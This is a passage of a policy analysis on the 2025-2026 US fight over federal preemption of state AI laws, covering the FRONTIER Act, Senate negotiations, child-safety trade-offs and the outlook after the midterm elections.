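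News of a different bargain came six days later. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) relayed an Axios report that the White House was negotiating a package with key senators and that Blackburn was leading the work on its text. Congress would block state AI regulation for three years and pass KOSA, the NO FAKES Act (which covers AI copies of people's voices and likenesses), and a national age-verification requirement. It is unclear from the report whether the block would have spared state child-safety laws.

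In July the administration turned to Colorado again, with a proposal that specifically mentioned the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination, about two months after Colorado had repealed it (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate talks

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill that month, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it proposed more federal regulation than the June draft and left states more authority.

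The strictest duties would depend mainly on what a company spends on AI. A "large" frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would qualify, but it would not face California's strictest duties, which begin at $500 million in revenue. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending, would also need a licensed independent organisation to assess its safety measures continually.

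The bill would also fill two of the gaps that appeared over the summer. Loss of control over a model would be a reportable incident, apparently even if nobody was hurt, which SB 53 requires, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a final one. The Secretary would have to state the basis for the suspension, and courts could review it. No other federal power could be used for that purpose, so if catastrophic risk was the government's reason for stopping access to Anthropic's models in June, the bill would have prevented it from doing so by private letter.

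The preemption clause covers only the subjects the bill itself regulates, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It expressly preserves general laws, rules on deployers and users, laws protecting minors and rules on a state's own use of AI. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. The ban covers only "new" obligations, so a court might let the existing laws stand unchanged, but the sponsors clearly expected to displace them.

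*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report in September on talks between Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a Senate version. Developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of an unsafe model, subject to challenge in court. Federal law would override state AI laws, but nobody had published a text showing which ones. The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

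On 28 September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described significant congressional action on AI before the midterm elections as unlikely. Democrats won both chambers in November. On 19 November Trahan released the revision of the FRONTIER Act that changes its federal standards from a maximum to a minimum, so that states could set stricter ones. The SAFE AI Act, proposed the same day, would also let stricter state laws stand.

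| Proposal | State product rules | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, to July 2025 | Blocked for ten years, later five | None in force yet; states could not have enforced any |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | Blocked, with talk of exceptions | Blocked |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Open to lawsuits and loss of federal money; the bill it calls for must spare child safety | Open to the same, and to a federal disclosure standard |
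| White House framework, March 2026 | Unduly burdensome ones displaced; general laws kept | Displaced, as rules on development |
| Great American AI Act, draft, June 2026 | Mostly kept, with some doubtful cases | Displaced for three years |
| White House offer to senators, June 2026 | Blocked for three years; any exceptions unknown | Blocked for three years |
| Administration proposal, July 2026 | Aimed at laws like Colorado's | Effect unknown |
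| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Kept | Displaced on risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Unclear, since no text exists | Apparently overridden |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Kept | Kept where stricter |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | Kept where stricter | Kept where stricter |

### Would product rules really survive?

The June draft and the July bill would preempt state frontier laws and leave state product rules alone, and the White House framework would do roughly the same. People who follow this debate often say that Congress intends this split, but the same two representatives wrote both the draft and the bill, so it is less of a trend than it sounds. The moratorium would have displaced both kinds of law, and the June offer to senators reportedly would have too.

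A reasonable argument for drawing the line there is that a state's rule on training in effect binds the whole country. The White House made this argument in March when it described AI development as interstate, and the argument is sound regardless of the lobbying for it.

But some product rules cover both development and deployment. The June draft defined development to include setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning a model, and testing it before release. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* read the draft as largely preserving state authority over deployment and consumer uses. Bullock thinks courts would have read the clause more broadly.

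His argument depends on the words "specifically regulating", which no earlier preemption statute contains. Courts could apply them to a state law's text or to its practical effect. The federal spam law, which preempts state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, suggests looking at the text. But Bullock finds that judges interpreting comparable wording in other statutes have mostly looked at the effect. In National Meat Association v. Harris, for example, federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and California had banned the sale of meat from pigs treated inhumanely. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, and upholding it would have let any state avoid preemption by regulating meat sales instead.

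A law on what a chatbot may say to a child could likewise be a command to developers if the only realistic way to obey it is to retrain the model. Bullock puts Idaho's chatbot law among the doubtful cases. He thinks the draft would almost certainly have preempted a Texas law that bans developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, since that law explicitly regulates development. The sponsors can't have wanted that result, which shows how easily a clause aimed at SB 53 can preempt other laws.

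The table applies his test to several laws that companies already face. The last column assumes courts would read the FRONTIER Act as its summary describes it.

| State law | How a company complies | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's ban on chatbot toys | Stops selling them | Survives | Survives |
| Washington's hourly notice to minors | Adds a timer | Survives | Survives |
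| Adam's Law on flattering children | Filters and instructions, perhaps training | Doubtful | Survives, as a law protecting minors |
| Colorado's new law on consequential decisions | Documents and notices, some from the developer | Falls, in Bullock's view | Probably survives |
| California's AB 2013 on training data | Publishes a summary | Falls, according to Trahan's office | Probably survives, since it isn't about catastrophic risk |
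| SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | Safety frameworks, reports and, in Illinois, audits | Fall | Fall, if "new" obligations include existing ones |

Under the June draft, product rules would have been safest from preemption where they had no effect on the model. The toy ban and the timer are secure because a company can comply without changing the model's weights. The duty on flattery is the rule in Adam's Law most likely to improve the model that everybody uses, but it is also one of the most exposed to preemption. A preemption clause written this way would leave states with many product rules but remove some that help govern general-purpose models.

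The FRONTIER Act largely avoids the problem by listing subjects instead of separating development from use. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on frontier AI auditing, had reservations about the June draft but praised the "narrower preemption" in the July bill, according to Capitol Releases. The bill would also have let Utah require the child-protection plans in HB 286 but not the plans for catastrophic risk.

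### Did product rules supply the case for preemption?

Product rules provoked much of the push for federal preemption in 2025. The moratorium on state AI laws was proposed before any state had a frontier law, so the patchwork its supporters complained about consisted mostly of rules on particular uses of AI. The December executive order opened with the same complaint about 50 different regimes, and its only example was Colorado's law. That law appeared in another federal proposal after the state had repealed it, which suggests that a bad product law can remain useful to opponents of state regulation long after it is no longer in force.

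Even in 2025, however, industry had other reasons to want a federal ceiling. A year earlier, it had fought California's SB 1047, a bill on testing frontier models that did not become law. We can't tell whether the moratorium would have been proposed without product rules, but frontier developers would surely have welcomed it.

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws had changed by July 2026. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte justified the FRONTIER Act as a uniform standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk, which are the subjects of frontier laws. The three states' frontier laws differ little, which weakens the complaint, but state rules on products such as toys and résumé screeners have no bearing on it. The bill also leaves product rules out of its preemption clause. If the main worry had been 15 states' chatbot laws, the bill would have preempted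 those and left frontier laws alone.

Product rules did provoke preemption, but they no longer seem to be its main cause. Trahan's interest in Mythos also suggests this, as does the administration's attack on a Utah bill about frontier companies.

### Did child safety defeat it?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, credited the defeat of the defense-bill language to state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, said that Americans wanted safeguards for "kids, workers, and families". ARI was part of the campaign and had reason to make it sound large. But Blackburn's withdrawal in July 2025 is good independent evidence, since it ended the compromise and she gave child safety as a reason. The letter that 50 Republican legislators sent to President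 Trump is further evidence that the issue can divide his party.

Child safety can't fully explain the vote against the moratorium. Unions worried about jobs and working conditions, and state legislators of both parties dislike losing power to Congress on any subject. Some senators may simply have objected to putting the moratorium in a budget bill. Still, it seems very unlikely that a campaign for incident reports on model weights would have won 99 votes.

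Product rules protected frontier laws in 2025, mostly by accident. The moratorium would have removed both, so parents who wanted rules for chatbots had to defeat all of it. Because states were still free to pass frontier laws, California enacted SB 53 that September, and New York and Illinois followed.

A narrower preemption clause breaks up this alliance. If Congress promises to leave chatbot laws alone, a parents' group has little reason to defend California's rules on catastrophic risk. Bullock thinks that if the June draft clearly displaced only the three frontier laws, child safety advocates and most AI safety groups would support it or stay neutral. The AI safety groups would at least get federal audits in exchange. That could be a good trade for them, so product rules wouldn't necessarily have left them worse off.

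No vote has tested this prediction. The nearest evidence is the reception of the FRONTIER Act. Its narrower clause won over at least one critic, Purser, but the Act had not become law when the elections changed what its sponsors could hope to pass.

### What child safety could buy

In its June offer to senators, the White House treated child safety as something to trade. Blackburn had said in 2025 that KOSA should come before preemption, and a year later the White House offered her both together. This is strong evidence that the administration had worked out who defeated the moratorium and what might satisfy them.

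The trade would have been a poor one for AI safety. None of the three federal measures deals with what a frontier model can do or how its developer tests it, so the states would have lost their frontier laws with no federal replacement. Child safety groups might not have done well either. KOSA mainly covers online platforms and may be a poor fit for an app that runs on a rented model, while Adam's Law and similar state laws were written for chatbots. The most important detail of the offer, whether those state laws would have survived, never became public. Free speech groups objected mainly to the age checks.

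The deal had not gone through when the Senate left for the elections. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety legislation. He may have been trying to complete that half of the bargain first, or there may not have been enough time for both.

The June House draft, by contrast, offered no child safety provisions. Bullock thinks this was a political mistake, because the draft might have displaced laws that powerful groups care about while giving those groups nothing in return. The FRONTIER Act avoided the mistake more simply, by leaving those laws alone.

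### Who wants what, and why

OpenAI wants federal rules for frontier models. On 2 June it published a blueprint that proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress turns recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology. This is consistent with its support for Adam's Law in California, because a developer can't easily train a separate model for one state and so gains more from a single federal rule on models than on chatbots. OpenAI would also rather have a law based on SB 53 than one written from scratch after a disaster. Obernolte makes a similar case when he promises developers clear rules. xAI has preferred to challenge individual state laws in court.

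The White House has wanted preemption more than federal rules. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, even after it had become worried about Mythos. Obernolte and Trahan were therefore offering the administration the preemption it had asked for, together with federal rules it might not accept.

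State legislators defend their power on grounds that don't depend on party. The Republicans who wrote to President Trump in March argued that state efforts were "fully consistent with conservative principles". State attorneys general would lose less than legislators under the House bills, since both versions let them receive reports and take part in enforcement, but they would be enforcing rules their states didn't write.

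Child safety groups mainly want to keep the laws they have won. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, says the states have already done far more on child safety and consumer protection than the June draft would. He wants a national standard to protect people at least as much as it preempts state law.

AI safety groups disagree about the June draft. Carson called its preemption clause a "generational mistake" because it would turn the current floor into a ceiling while the technology is changing fast, and ARI ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. Bullock shares his worry that preemption would block laws that states might pass in 2027 and later, when the risks are more obvious, but he thinks the states can't do the job alone. Illinois has given no agency explicit power to write rules for its audits, and developers will choose and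 pay their auditors, so he expects auditors to compete to cause developers the least trouble. The June draft would have let a federal agency license auditors, set minimum standards and remove bad ones.

That is a serious argument for federal law, and the record of New York's hiring audits supports it. Americans for Responsible Innovation would go further and have the government itself supply the assurance at first, because no independent private market for it exists yet. If the group is right, the auditors trained under product laws have not given Congress much to build on.

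### After the midterms

Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to last, although a federal standard is possible. A broad moratorium on state laws now looks very unlikely. The clearest sign of the change is Trahan's revision. In July, when she needed Republican votes, she could accept a federal ceiling on state rules, but less than three weeks after the elections she was offering a floor that states could exceed.

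But President Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, and Democrats would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes this will push both sides towards light rules that address the main concerns. The result could just as easily be no law, because Democrats have little reason to accept a federal ceiling that would weaken protections states already have, and the president has little reason to sign a federal floor that does not preempt state laws.

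The outgoing Congress sits until 3 January, and Republicans could again try to attach a preemption clause to a must-pass bill, as they did with the defense bill a year ago. The elections don't affect the December order, so the task force can keep suing and the administration can keep writing to legislators in states its party controls. That pressure may matter more to a state such as Utah than anything Congress does. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast, but a lawsuit can't revive a bill that legislators dropped because the White House disliked it.

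The frontier AI laws of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress meets. Companies would save less from federal preemption after that date, because they would already have hired people to comply. The chatbot laws in Oregon and Washington take effect the same day, giving parents in two more states protections that preemption could remove.
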